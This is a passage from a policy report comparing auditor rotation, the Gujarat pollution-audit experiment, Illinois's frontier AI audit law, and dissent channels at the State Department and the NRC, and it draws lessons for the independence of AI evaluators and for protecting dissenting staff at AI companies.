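A new auditor did not approve last year's work, so she has no reason to defend it, and she may notice things her predecessor had stopped seeing. Accountants call this a fresh look. She also has no friends yet among the people she audits. Lennox (2014), in *Auditor tenure and rotation*, adds a financial reason for rotation. An auditor who expects to earn $10 a year from a client for ten years risks losing $100 if she annoys it, but only $50 if she must leave after five years.

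A fixed term would similarly reduce an embedded evaluator's fear of losing access, because her stay would end on a known date whatever she wrote.

The main drawback of rotation is the loss of local knowledge, such as which team's test results always look better than they are. Lennox points out that a fixed term also discourages auditors from acquiring this knowledge, because they have less time to use it. Richard Hatfield, an accounting professor quoted in Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011), estimated that a new audit partner needs two to three years to learn a client, and a new audit firm perhaps a year more. A partner on a five-year term would therefore spend about half of it learning.

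AI companies change faster than most businesses. An evaluator's knowledge of last year's models soon becomes outdated, so the company and the public lose less when she leaves, but her knowledge of the people and their habits stays useful longer.

### Rotation rules for financial auditors

Rotation rules can apply to the individual accountants who run an audit or to the whole audit firm. The United States requires only individuals to rotate. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the lead partner on a public company's audit, and the partner who reviews her work, must leave the audit after five consecutive years. The European Union requires both individuals and firms to rotate.

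| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Longest term for senior partners | 5 years | 7 years |
| Gap before they can return | 5 years | 3 years |
| Longest term for the audit firm | No limit | 10 years, with extensions |

Accountancy Europe (2022) sets out the European limits on partners, and Better Regulation's *Article 17 Duration of the audit engagement* (2016) gives the ten-year limit on firms. Countries can set shorter limits. They can also let a firm stay for up to 20 years if the company invites public bids after the first ten, or up to 24 if the company employs more than one audit firm at once, according to guidelines from CEAOB, the committee of European audit regulators.

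Lead audit partners in the US could once serve a client for seven years and return after two. Congress shortened the term after the energy company Enron went bankrupt and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed. The regulator's staff also explained, in answers reproduced by PwC (2003), that if a partner moves to another audit firm and keeps the same client, her earlier years with that client still count toward the limit. A similar rule for AI would stop an evaluator from resetting the limit by moving from METR to Apollo while still assessing Anthropic.

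Supporters of firm rotation argue that replacing one person leaves most of the relationship between auditor and client intact. Lennox notes that junior staff and managers do much of the audit work, and they can become too trusting as well. The law professor Stephen Bainbridge similarly objected in Treasury & Risk that the institutions' relationship continues after the personal one ends. Hatfield's research with two colleagues found that auditors and clients grow more familiar with each other over time, but that rotating firms added little to the benefit of rotating individuals.

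Several governments have tried firm rotation and given it up. Spain introduced a nine-year limit in 1988 and dropped it in 1995, before it had forced any company to change auditors. South Korea's seven-year limit took effect in 2006 and lasted three years. Lennox finds the official reasons unpersuasive. A Spanish official cited the cost of training new auditors and said that competition between audit firms had already increased, but did not mention the quality of audits. Governments found the rule inconvenient, but their reversals don't show that it failed.

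For AI companies, the choice of rule depends on whether the loyalty is confined to one evaluator or shared across the evaluator's organization. If one METR evaluator has become too fond of Anthropic's safety team, METR can send someone else. But Gyges's complaint was about social ties between the two organizations, and replacing one METR employee with another would do little about those.

### What happens when an audit partner changes

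The largest US study, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017), found little sign that audits get worse the longer a partner stays or improve when a new one takes over. It used confidential data from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects US auditors, on 3,333 companies and six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014. The data included 3,852 changes of partner, about 62% of them forced by the five-year limit.

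Nobody can observe audit quality directly, so the study used indirect measures. One was how much of a company's reported profit came from accruals, which are entries, such as estimates of bad debts, that managers can adjust to flatter the accounts. Others included later corrections to the accounts and problems found by inspectors. The study compared each company with itself over time, so lasting differences between companies could not explain the result. It was large enough to detect a yearly change in accruals of 0.07% of a company's assets, or $700,000 for a company with $1 billion in assets.

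Almost none of these measures changed with the partner's time in the job. The exception was corrections to past accounts, which companies announced more often in the two years after a rotation. This suggests that new partners find their predecessors' mistakes, but new errors were no less common in those two years, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?* (2020). If AI evaluators behave similarly, a newcomer should start by rechecking her predecessor's most important conclusions, but shouldn't be expected to spot new problems any better than her predecessor did. Corrections are also less useful in AI than in accounting, because a company can't undo what people have already done with a dangerous model.

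Audit partners and their teams put in more hours in the first year after a rotation, although clients paid lower fees. At large and complex clients, the next partner often shadowed the outgoing one before taking over. In the published version, Gipper and colleagues describe these as the firms' costly efforts to minimize disruption, and Gipper told CPA Practice Advisor that the efforts probably help explain why the fresh look brought so little benefit.

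Shadowing could also reduce that benefit if the outgoing partner explains which oddities in the accounts are harmless, because the new partner may then never examine them properly. Like the new researchers discussed earlier, an AI evaluator could avoid this by reviewing the evidence before her predecessor briefs her.

A second US study had far fewer cases but reached a similar conclusion. As CPA Practice Advisor reports, Robert Whited and three colleagues searched 1.3 million company filings and found 171 partner changes forced by the five-year limit. Audit quality did not decline during partners' terms or improve after they left. The team found some evidence that serious errors became more likely in the first year or so under a new partner, but urged caution because such errors are rare.

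Neither study can show what would happen without a limit, because lead partners in both were supposed to leave within five years. Gipper and colleagues suggest that the short five-year limit, or other features of US auditing, may prevent a decline. US auditors face regular inspections, investors who study the accounts, and expensive lawsuits when audits fail. AI evaluators face very little of this, so the reassuring US result may not apply to them.

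Studies from outside the United States have had mixed results. Gipper and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Lennox, Wu and Zhang in which forced rotation of partners improved audits, and others in which audits got worse or did not change. Weaker oversight abroad might make rotation more valuable there, but the different results could also come from differences in the studies' methods.

*Exploring the term of the auditor-client relationship and the quality of earnings* (Myers, Myers and Omer, 2003) is the usual evidence for long relationships. It found that companies with longer-serving auditors generally reported less extreme accruals, even after allowing for the company's age, size, growth and cash flow. Myers, Myers and Omer concluded that experienced auditors restrain managers more. Another explanation is that well-run companies keep their auditors while troubled ones change them, in which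 case long relationships would indicate good accounts rather than cause them. The companies were also free to keep or change their auditors, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when a rule forces auditors out.

Gipper and colleagues found evidence of a similar problem among partners. Some left before their five years were up, and the clients of those who left without an ordinary explanation, such as retirement or promotion, had been more likely to need corrections to their accounts. Audit firms apparently remove some partners whose work is poor, so those who stay the full term are a selected group, and a simple comparison would make long service look better than it is.

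Changing the whole audit firm was more disruptive. In the first year, the new firm charged less and worked many more hours. It was more likely to report serious weaknesses in the client's controls, and inspectors were more likely to find fault with its audit. The new firm may have reported more weaknesses because it was looking at the client afresh, while the inspectors' findings suggest that it did not yet know the client. However, companies or auditors had chosen most of these changes, sometimes perhaps because of a dispute, so a scheduled change might go better.

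### Resident examiners at banks and nuclear plants

Financial auditors visit periodically, whereas an embedded AI evaluator sees the same people every day. In this respect she is more like the examiners whom US regulators keep at the largest banks, the model Amodei had in mind, or the resident inspectors whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants. A resident inspector may live in the same small town as the plant's engineers and send her children to the same school. The Commission limits how long she can stay at one plant, to protect her objectivity.

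Rotating to a new site is easier for such an inspector than it would be for an AI evaluator. The inspector keeps her employer, salary and legal authority, and much of what she knows about one reactor applies to the next. An evaluator who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI also keeps her employer, but she has no legal authority at either company and depends on OpenAI for access. OpenAI may not want someone who has just spent two years reading its rival's training plans.

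Banking also offers an alternative to replacing an examiner permanently. State and federal regulators take turns examining many state-chartered US banks. When the schedule is fixed in advance, a bank cannot arrange to get the more lenient examiner in a bad year. Alternation also lets outsiders compare the examiners. If one agency regularly rates the same banks higher than the other does, at least one agency's ratings are inaccurate. Ordinary rotation rarely allows this comparison, because the old examiner does not return.

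Two evaluators could take turns at AI companies in the same way, with METR assessing a company in the spring and a government institute assessing it in the autumn. It would take years to tell whether their judgments consistently differed, because five companies would give only five pairs of assessments a year, and the models would change between the spring and autumn assessments. The evaluators could find out sooner by separately judging the same evidence once a year.

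Many countries make banks change their outside auditors even when they let other companies keep theirs. Singapore introduced such a rule for local banks in 2002. One official reason, quoted by Lennox, was that auditors might identify "too closely with the banks' practices and cultures", a concern very similar to the one about AI evaluators. Singapore suspended the rule in 2008 because changing auditors during the financial crisis would have cost too much, and it had not restored the rule by 2012.

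Lennox finds this strange, because most audit failures are discovered when companies fail. An AI company would face the same temptation just before a major launch, when everyone would prefer an evaluator who already knows the system. But her familiarity may do the most harm at that point. A rotation rule for AI should probably set the dates in advance and let someone outside the company decide on any exception.

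### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on independent auditors, run in the Indian state of Gujarat, suggests that who chooses and pays an auditor matters a great deal, and that rotation does not make up for a bad arrangement. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 industrial plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat.

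Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and sent the results to the regulator. They needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could bar them for false reports. Gujarat also already required rotation, since an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

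But each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees ($480), well below the roughly 40,000 rupees a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost. Many auditors apparently skipped some of the measurements. Plants could shop around for a favourable report, and auditors known for leniency could expect more business.

The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system with four changes:

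- The research team chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

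Late in the second year, engineers also checked some plants under the old system without warning the auditors. The table gives the share of pollution readings within the legal limit, calculated from the study's published estimates.

| | According to auditors | According to the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% |
| New system | 67% | 62% |

Under the old system, auditors wrongly reported 29 of every 100 readings as legal. The new system cut this to about 5. Honest error could hardly explain the pattern of false readings. For soot and dust in the air, auditors under the old system placed 73% of plants just below the limit, in the top quarter of the legal range. The engineers found only 19% there, and 59% over the limit.

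Some firms worked under both systems at once (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second). They reported higher pollution at the plants they had been assigned than at the plants that had hired them, so the difference in reporting was not simply due to better auditors signing up for the better-paid system. Pollution itself also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. These plants had good reason to respond because the regulator punished severe violations harshly. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten plants in the study.

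The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show which of them worked. Random assignment may have stopped plants from choosing lenient auditors. Higher pay may have made honest work affordable, or given auditors more to lose if the regulator barred them. Repeat readings may have made auditors afraid of being caught. To separate the effects, the researchers would have needed plants with every combination of the four changes. That is 16 groups of about 30 plants each, which is probably too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The researchers have some evidence that rewarding accuracy helped on its own in the second year, but that evidence does not come from random assignment.

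The changes may also depend on one another. Duflo and colleagues argue that an auditor who was paid more but not checked could simply keep the extra money. If she were checked but not randomly assigned, she would still want a reputation for leniency. She might also be unable to afford the measurements if she were randomly assigned without a fixed fee. An AI regulator that adopted only the cheapest of the four changes might therefore get less than a quarter of the benefit.

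The findings are most relevant to an evaluator's financial stake. These auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, too little to absorb its outlook, and many probably knew that their numbers were false. An embedded AI evaluator could be honest and still lose her independence. A second evaluator who shared her assumptions about which tests matter would not catch this by repeating her measurements. Pollution is also much easier to measure than the danger of an AI model, so a wrong reading is easier to prove.

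### Who would choose and pay AI auditors

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI companies, but its law has each company choose and pay its own auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to MINT Lab, a research newsletter. These developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate to ensure compliance (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

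The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a summary of the bill before it became law, describes two financial safeguards. The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer beyond the fee, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The second rule prevents a developer from paying extra for a good report, but a developer that dislikes a report can still hire a different auditor the next year, and the hope of being rehired was one of the main reasons for auditors to lie in Gujarat.

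A fixed term would reduce this pressure if the developer could neither dismiss the auditor early nor reappoint her. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the bill's requirements on auditors' access and on how developers report, keep and publish the results, but does not mention a limit on an auditor's term. Rotation would not remove all the pressure, because the auditor would still need her next client. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a reputation for strictness at one could discourage all the others from hiring her.

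Illinois may also have difficulty checking the auditors' work. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted reports, although developers must keep them for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards. Gujarat's checks worked because somebody could compare the auditor's readings with a second set. An Illinois regulator with only a redacted summary could not do that. The stored reports could at least help with rotation if each new auditor received her predecessor's in full.

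The Illinois law still goes further than those in California and New York, neither of which requires independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. Those states only require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls a self-described policy commitment. Companies also chose and paid their own auditors when financial auditing began, and mostly still do. But inspections and lawsuits now discourage lenient financial audits, and AI auditing would start without them.

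*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a more ambitious proposal. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, runs AVERI, a research institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies. The paper calls for auditors to disclose all financial ties to the companies, for standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and for cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors. A nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board would oversee the auditors under government-approved standards and could strip them of their accreditation. This would supply some of the outside pressure that may keep American audit partners honest.

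The paper's summary does not include rotation among these safeguards. It also recommends continuous monitoring of fast-changing systems, with new reviews after major releases or serious incidents. Auditors who know the company well would find this easier, which strengthens the case against short terms. But automated monitoring could continue when a new auditor takes over and different people interpret the results.

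Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. MINT Lab reports that AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of their models. Brundage has suggested that companies contribute to a common fund, or that they "can pay but not select". Both ideas resemble parts of the Gujarat reform. Illinois could adopt the first two of that reform's four changes through an industry fund and an outside body that assigns auditors. It could adopt the third by having a second evaluator repeat a random fifth of the tests.

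Paying auditors for accuracy would be harder, because nobody can score their predictions of catastrophe in time to reward them. Some of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could gain a lot of work from mandatory audits. This is a reason to examine the proposal closely, although people who have evaluated AI companies are also the obvious people to write it.

### Whether there are enough evaluators to rotate

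Evaluators are scarce, but rotation need not require many more of them, because teams can swap companies. Suppose six frontier companies each have a team of six evaluators. If every team moves to another company after three years, 36 people are still enough. However, each team would need time to learn about its new company. If that takes six months, as assumed earlier for a secondee, the team would lose a sixth of its three-year term. If it takes the two to three years that Hatfield estimated for audit partners, a three-year term would be close to useless.

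Companies could reduce this problem by replacing people gradually. A team of six could lose two members each year and gain two from elsewhere. Everyone would still leave after three years, but four of the six would always have at least a year's experience of the company. But those four could pass on their assumptions to the two newcomers. Lennox expects a fresh look to be more effective when the whole team changes, so a company might replace people gradually and occasionally bring in a completely new team for a review.

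Having evaluators swap companies works only if the evaluators differ from one another. AI safety is a closely knit field, so a new team from another nonprofit may have much the same blind spots as the last one. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who lack some of the necessary skills could use subcontractors or form consortia. Either arrangement could also bring in people who think differently, such as a nuclear inspector or a computer security specialist, to work alongside AI researchers.

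Cooling-off periods would strain the supply of evaluators more than rotation would. If a fifth of the 36 evaluators left each year and all their replacements came from AI companies, about seven recruits a year would have to wait before starting. With a one-year wait, keeping 36 evaluators at work would require 43 people. A narrower rule that barred recruits only from assessing their former employer could solve most of the problem, but a recruit might still go easy on a company she hoped to join later, as the patent examiners did.

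Brundage and colleagues consider the shortage of audit providers one of the most urgent challenges and want more providers quickly, without a loss of quality. Illinois will need qualified auditors in about thirteen months. If the state required rotation immediately, developers might have to replace a competent evaluator with an incompetent one.

US accounting rules already make an exception for this situation. An audit firm with fewer than five public clients and fewer than ten partners does not have to rotate its partners if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board reviews each affected audit at least once every three years. AI evaluators could start under a similar exception, with an outside body reviewing their work more often because AI models change so much in three years. The exception would end once an evaluator had enough trained staff to replace a team without lowering its standards.

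## Formal dissent channels at the US State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

A dissent channel gives people inside an organization a formal way to disagree with a decision, and promises them a reply and protection from retaliation. The US State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have each had one for more than forty years. The State Department's channel only makes leaders aware of a disagreement, while the NRC investigates it and reaches a conclusion, according to *Stifling Dissent*, a comparison of channels at six federal agencies by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group.

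### How the State Department's channel works

During the Vietnam War, diplomats in Saigon had trouble getting bad news to Washington. One recalled that superiors kept rewriting reports to make the South Vietnamese government look better, according to Kopp's *The State of Dissent in the Foreign Service*. In 1970 about 250 State Department employees, including 50 diplomats, signed a statement against the US bombing of Cambodia. President Nixon wanted to fire them, but the department resisted.

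The State Department gave its officials a right to dissent in February 1971 and issued the first instructions that November. As Berndt and Holzer explain in *The State Department Dissent Channel*, those instructions did not oblige anyone to act on a dissent. The Open Forum, an association of younger officers, objected. In April 1972 the department made its Policy Planning Staff, which works directly for the secretary of state, responsible for distributing and answering dissent messages.

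The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998) allowed any US citizen on the regular staff of the department, or of related agencies such as the foreign aid agency USAID, to send a message about foreign policy. Contractors, retirees and foreign employees could not. Employees did not need a superior's approval, and an ambassador who received a message had to forward it promptly even if he disagreed with it. The Policy Planning Staff had to acknowledge it within two working days and normally give a substantive reply within 30 to 60. The Congressional Research Service (2017) gives the same deadlines.

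Anyone who retaliated against an author faced discipline, including possible dismissal. Performance reviews could not criticize an author for using the channel or mark them down for the views in a message. This matters to diplomats because those who aren't promoted within a set time must leave the service.

### What the messages changed

The best-known dissent message, also one of the earliest, came from the US consulate in Dhaka in April 1971. Staff there asked their government to act against the Pakistani army's killing of Bengalis in what is now Bangladesh. They did not know that Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, was using Pakistan as a go-between in secret talks with China. US policy did not change. The department recalled the consul general, Archer Blood, who had endorsed the message, and his career never recovered.

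In 2016, 51 officials called for a more forceful US military role in Syria in a dissent message, which leaked to the press. John Kerry, then secretary of state, met several of them, and news reports said he sympathized with them. The message received unusually serious attention, but POGO reports no change in policy. In January 2017, more than 1,000 employees signed a message against President Trump's first ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries. It also leaked, and the White House press secretary said the signers should "get with the program or they can go". Its main author told POGO that she never felt punished, but she believed another person involved had been.

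In 2013 the diplomat David Holmes sent a less publicized message that seems to have had more effect. He argued that overlapping responsibilities for Afghanistan and Pakistan made US diplomacy there less effective. According to an award he later received, department leaders reassessed their approach, and a press report said that the Obama administration planned to close the special office he had criticized. Holmes was asking the department to organize its work better, whereas the diplomats who wrote about Syria wanted the president to reverse a decision about war, which the secretary of state could not do alone.

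The department has sometimes confirmed retaliation but done little about it. In 1978 an employment board found that an ambassador had punished Arthur Purcell, a labour officer in Australia, for using the channel. The board removed several poor ratings from Purcell's file but imposed no penalty on the ambassador, who stayed in office for three more years. In the 1990s the department formally reprimanded its ambassador to Ireland for retaliating against two subordinates, but she also kept her job.

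### Whether the channel used dissent or contained it

Hannah Gurman, who wrote a book on dissent in the State Department, argues that the channel let leaders officially encourage dissent while removing its main threat, that officials would criticize policy in public. William Macomber, a senior official when the channel began, said of dissent that "we want to keep it in the house". Kopp, a former diplomat, says only a handful of the hundreds of messages have affected policy. He still thinks dissent should stay confidential, because a leaked message with a thousand signatures will be used in a partisan fight that officials will lose.

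Berndt and Holzer disagree that the channel has little influence. They write that messages have prompted policy reviews, shifted timetables, and influenced leaders' thinking on the same problem years later. Antony Blinken, secretary of state from 2021 to 2025, said he read and answered every message. But Berndt is a historian at the department, and Holzer used to oversee the channel. The recent messages that would support their case are still classified, so outsiders can't check it.

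Both views may be right, since leaders can learn from a message and also be glad it didn't appear in a newspaper. Gurman's argument is more convincing when the dissenter wants to stop a policy that leaders are committed to. Joseph Cassidy used the channel about five years after the invasion of Iraq to challenge the embassy's political strategy. Much later, he heard informally that his memo had merit, though not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks". Without the channel, he might have taken his argument to Congress or the press.

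The channel still existed in 2026, though its position was uncertain. In April 2025 the State Department (2025) marked its manual's entries on the Policy Planning Staff and the Open Forum, which run and monitor the channel, as "currently under review". Its 2026 rules on public communications still mention an internal dissent channel and exempt messages sent through it from review. Ten diplomats used the channel in March 2025 to oppose the dismantling of USAID. Their message achieved far less than they had asked for, though the Foreign Service Journal (2026), published by the association that gave them an award, credits it with starting discussions inside the government and prompting questions from Congress.

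### How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles disagreement

The NRC has one procedure for objecting to a draft and another for objecting to a position it has already adopted. Staff object to a draft through the non-concurrence process, which dates from 2006. Suppose an engineer is reviewing a draft safety approval for a power plant and thinks it underestimates the risk of flooding. Under the rules in NRC (2020), she first talks to her supervisor. If they can't agree, she writes her reasons on a form, and the relevant managers respond. The approver for her case is normally the senior executive one level above the person who will sign the document.

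The form then stays with the draft, so every later reviewer can read her objection. The person due to sign can sign anyway or send the document back for more work. If the document goes to the five-member commission that heads the agency, the form goes with it. Managers should adjust the schedule where they can, and they are not allowed to blame her for the delay.

If the agency has already adopted its position, she can file a differing professional opinion. The NRC created this procedure in 1980, a year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. It is longer:

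1. She submits her opinion in writing, after trying to settle the matter informally or explaining why she hasn't. If she wants to stay anonymous, a manager can act as her surrogate and pass messages back and forth.
2. The programme manager helps set up a panel of at least three people who know the subject. Where possible, they come from outside the chains of command involved, and one should come from a list that she supplies.
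3. The panel writes a summary of the dispute that all sides accept. It then reads internal documents, interviews staff and reports its conclusions.
4. A senior manager, usually the head of the office or region responsible, decides what to do and explains the decision to her.
5. If she is an NRC employee, she can appeal to the agency's executive director for operations, or to the commission itself if the office reports directly to it. Contractors can file an opinion but, according to POGO, cannot appeal.

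The panel is fairly independent, but it only advises. The manager who decides may run the office that adopted the disputed position. UCS's *NRC's Decision Making* points out that the dissenter cannot count on a sympathetic majority, since her nominee is only one of three or more members. The US Energy Department's version of the process has a stronger rule, under which a manager needs a senior official's approval to depart from the panel's recommendation.

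The NRC aims to decide on a formal dissent within 135 business days and to settle any appeal within another 77 (NRC, 2023), which adds up to almost ten months. Most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, although the target was then 120. A correction that arrives after ten months can still be useful at a nuclear plant, which runs for decades, but an AI company might have replaced the disputed model by then.

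In 2019 an NRC employee's differing opinion about reactor fuel led to changes, but only after he appealed the agency's initial rejection. The executive director then thanked him and wrote that the agency had made, or would make, several important changes to its procedures because of him. POGO says the case led the NRC to clarify its policies, but does not say whether the agency changed its decision about the fuel.

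### What the NRC learned about reprisal

The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) contains a partly redacted study of whether the agency's staff were afraid to disagree. The study looked for reprisal, which it defined to include harassment by colleagues as well as punishment by managers. It also looked for a chilling effect, meaning a perception that managers discourage staff from raising concerns or that those who do will suffer for it.

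Staff had become much less afraid over the long run. The share who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015. The share who thought people could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal rose from 37% in 2002 to 64% in 2015. But neither figure had changed significantly since 2009, and other results from 2015 were worrying:

- 20% had heard of someone in the past year who met a negative reaction after raising a differing view.
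- 49% believed that management actively tried to detect and prevent retaliation, down from 57% in 2012.
- About a third thought that using the formal procedures harmed a person's career, and about half didn't know.
- About 15% would not use the procedures, and 82% of these gave fear of negative consequences as the reason.

Yet the study found only about five reports of reprisal in three years. Either reprisal was rare or people did not report it. The study suggests that employees may have expected disbelief or further punishment, but it has no firm data on this. It concludes that the evidence does not show that reprisal was widespread.

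Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, interprets the same figures more harshly, arguing that the NRC meets its own definition of a chilled workplace. He worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has long criticized the agency. The NRC does meet the definition, but most large organizations probably do too, because it requires only that several people share the perception. The study's comparison with nuclear plants is more damaging. About 20% of NRC staff thought that speaking up could lead to reprisal, and when 20% or more of a plant's workers fear retaliation, the NRC has usually thought that the plant's managers may need to act.

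The figures for people who had used the procedures look terrible but are very weak evidence. POGO reports that 100% of respondents to a 2016 survey about differing professional opinions said they had suffered for using the procedure. Lochbaum, who obtained an uncensored copy, points out that this could be a single person. In an earlier survey, 75% of respondents who had used non-concurrence said they received a worse performance rating because of it. The agency's inspector general checked such complaints in 2010 and found several people whose ratings had dropped right after they objected, but could not show that the objection was the cause.

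According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, reviews in 1987, 1989 and 1994 all found that staff feared reprisals for using the procedure, even though the rules had banned retaliation for years.

### Choices in designing a channel

An AI company that wants a dissent channel could learn from both agencies, whatever legal protections it gives its staff. At a minimum, the company would need to require a reply to each dissent, but that requirement alone may achieve little. Former State Department employees told POGO that some replies simply repeated the existing policy. A better rule would require whoever replies to answer each of the dissenter's main reasons and say what evidence would change the decision.

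The company also has to choose who rules on an objection. A manager who has promised a launch date is a poor judge of an objection to the launch. The NRC's panel partly solves this problem, and the company could go further by also giving the final decision to someone outside the launch team's chain of command. It should also settle whether a launch waits while an objection is reviewed. NASA usually puts a contested decision on hold. Its managers can go ahead before the dispute is over, but only if they acknowledge the dissent and accept responsibility for the risk. This rule would suit an AI company well, because it stops a minor complaint from blocking a launch and makes a named person accountable for overriding a serious one.

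A written record lets people check later who was right. If a safety researcher warned in March that a filter would fail and it failed in June, the company can find out who dismissed the warning and why. The record is less useful if nobody outside the organization can see it. The State Department took more than 30 years to release a memo by Thomas Boyatt, a diplomat who criticized US policy on Cyprus in the 1970s, and did so only after losing a lawsuit. At the NRC, a dissenter can ask the agency to publish the case file, with or without her name, but managers decide what to release.

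Anonymity is harder to provide. In NASA's separate safety reporting system, which people have used about 25 times a year, a contractor removes names before officials see a report. That works in a large agency, but so few people at an AI company may know about a failed test that managers could guess who objected, as they could with OpenAI's attestation requests. An anonymous author also can't easily defend her argument or get credit if she turns out to be right.

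The NRC study proposed that a panel advise managers before they took personnel action against someone who had recently dissented. In one of the study's examples, a supervisor wants to lower an employee's rating for written communication because her non-concurrence was badly written. The panel would ask whether her other writing had also got worse, and might advise against the lower rating if it hadn't. Several members of the group that produced the study thought such a panel unnecessary or inappropriate.

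Neither agency seems to track what happens to dissenters' careers. The NRC counts allegations of reprisal, but someone whose colleagues stop inviting her to meetings may never make one. From 2010 to 2018, staff used the two NRC procedures about 160 times. If 40% of similar colleagues earned a promotion within five years but only 20% of dissenters did, comparing about 80 dissenters with 80 colleagues would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Even allowing for people who filed more than once, the NRC could probably have used its own records to check for a gap that large.

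Such a comparison would have to account for the fact that dissenters may have been unpopular, or stalled in their careers, before they objected. A single AI company would take years to accumulate enough cases, so several would need to pool their records, perhaps through an outside researcher.

### Real dissenters and appointed critics

A company could avoid much of this trouble by appointing a devil's advocate to argue against each launch. She needs no protection, since everyone knows that she is only doing what she was told. But colleagues can discount her arguments because she would have objected to any launch, and she can drop the point when the meeting ends without feeling that she has failed.

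A sincere dissenter usually has a reason the others lack, such as a test result that only she has examined closely. The consulate staff in Dhaka objected because of what was happening around them. An official in Washington assigned to argue against the policy could have listed general objections to supporting Pakistan, but would not have known what the consulate staff knew. Sincere dissenters also persist after a first rejection, as the person who wrote the reactor fuel opinion did.

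An appointed critic is still better than silence, and can help a team check that it has considered the obvious objections. But a company with an appointed critic may feel it has dealt with dissent and listen less carefully to the engineer who is truly worried. If its time and money are limited, it would probably do better to spend them on protecting that engineer.

### Why a channel cannot protect how people form their views

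Even a good dissent channel is useful only to people who still disagree. A safety researcher who has gradually come to share her colleagues' calm about an alarming test result has no dissent to submit.

Low use of a dissent channel is hard to interpret because a count of messages doesn't show why people aren't writing. The State Department received almost nine dissent messages a year on average between 1972 and 2017. When use fell under President Reagan, many officers said they were afraid of the channel, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service*, while a senior official suggested that the decline might be a sign of success. People may also stop writing because they have come to agree with their leaders for reasons that have little to do with evidence.

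The advice organizations give dissenters can lead them to narrow their objections. Holzer recommends that dissenters show how their position fits the institution's mission and demonstrate their loyalty to the group. This is sensible advice for persuading a secretary of state, but a safety researcher who thinks her company should not be building its next model at all would find it hard to follow and might raise a smaller complaint instead.

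The State Department's early dissenters were often young. Kopp cites a count of 266 diplomats who resigned in 1968, 80% of them junior. Younger officers in the Open Forum also pushed for the duty to reply. They had spent less time absorbing the department's outlook, though they also belonged to the generation that was fighting the war. An AI company could look for the same pattern by asking all its safety staff each year which decision they most disagree with and why. If newcomers name serious problems that long-serving staff no longer mention, someone outside the team should re-examine the evidence on those problems.

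## Protection for dissenting staff at AI companies

Until May 2024, researchers who left OpenAI could lose shares worth millions of dollars if they refused to give up the right to criticize it. OpenAI has since dropped that threat, and companies and governments have promised to protect staff who report dangers. Most of these promises are more useful to staff who have seen a rule broken than to staff who think a model is more dangerous than their managers do.

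### OpenAI's exit agreements

A non-disparagement agreement forbids people to criticize a company even if they rely only on public facts, whereas a confidentiality agreement forbids them to reveal secrets. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, describes how OpenAI pressed departing employees to promise never to criticize the company or reveal that they had made this promise. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. OpenAI appears to have used this threat since 2017.

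Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI for two years, refused to sign the agreement when he resigned in April 2024. The equity he risked made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million. He confirmed his refusal in an online comment on 11 May, and Vox published an investigation of the agreements on 17 May. The next day, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would not cancel any former employee's vested equity.

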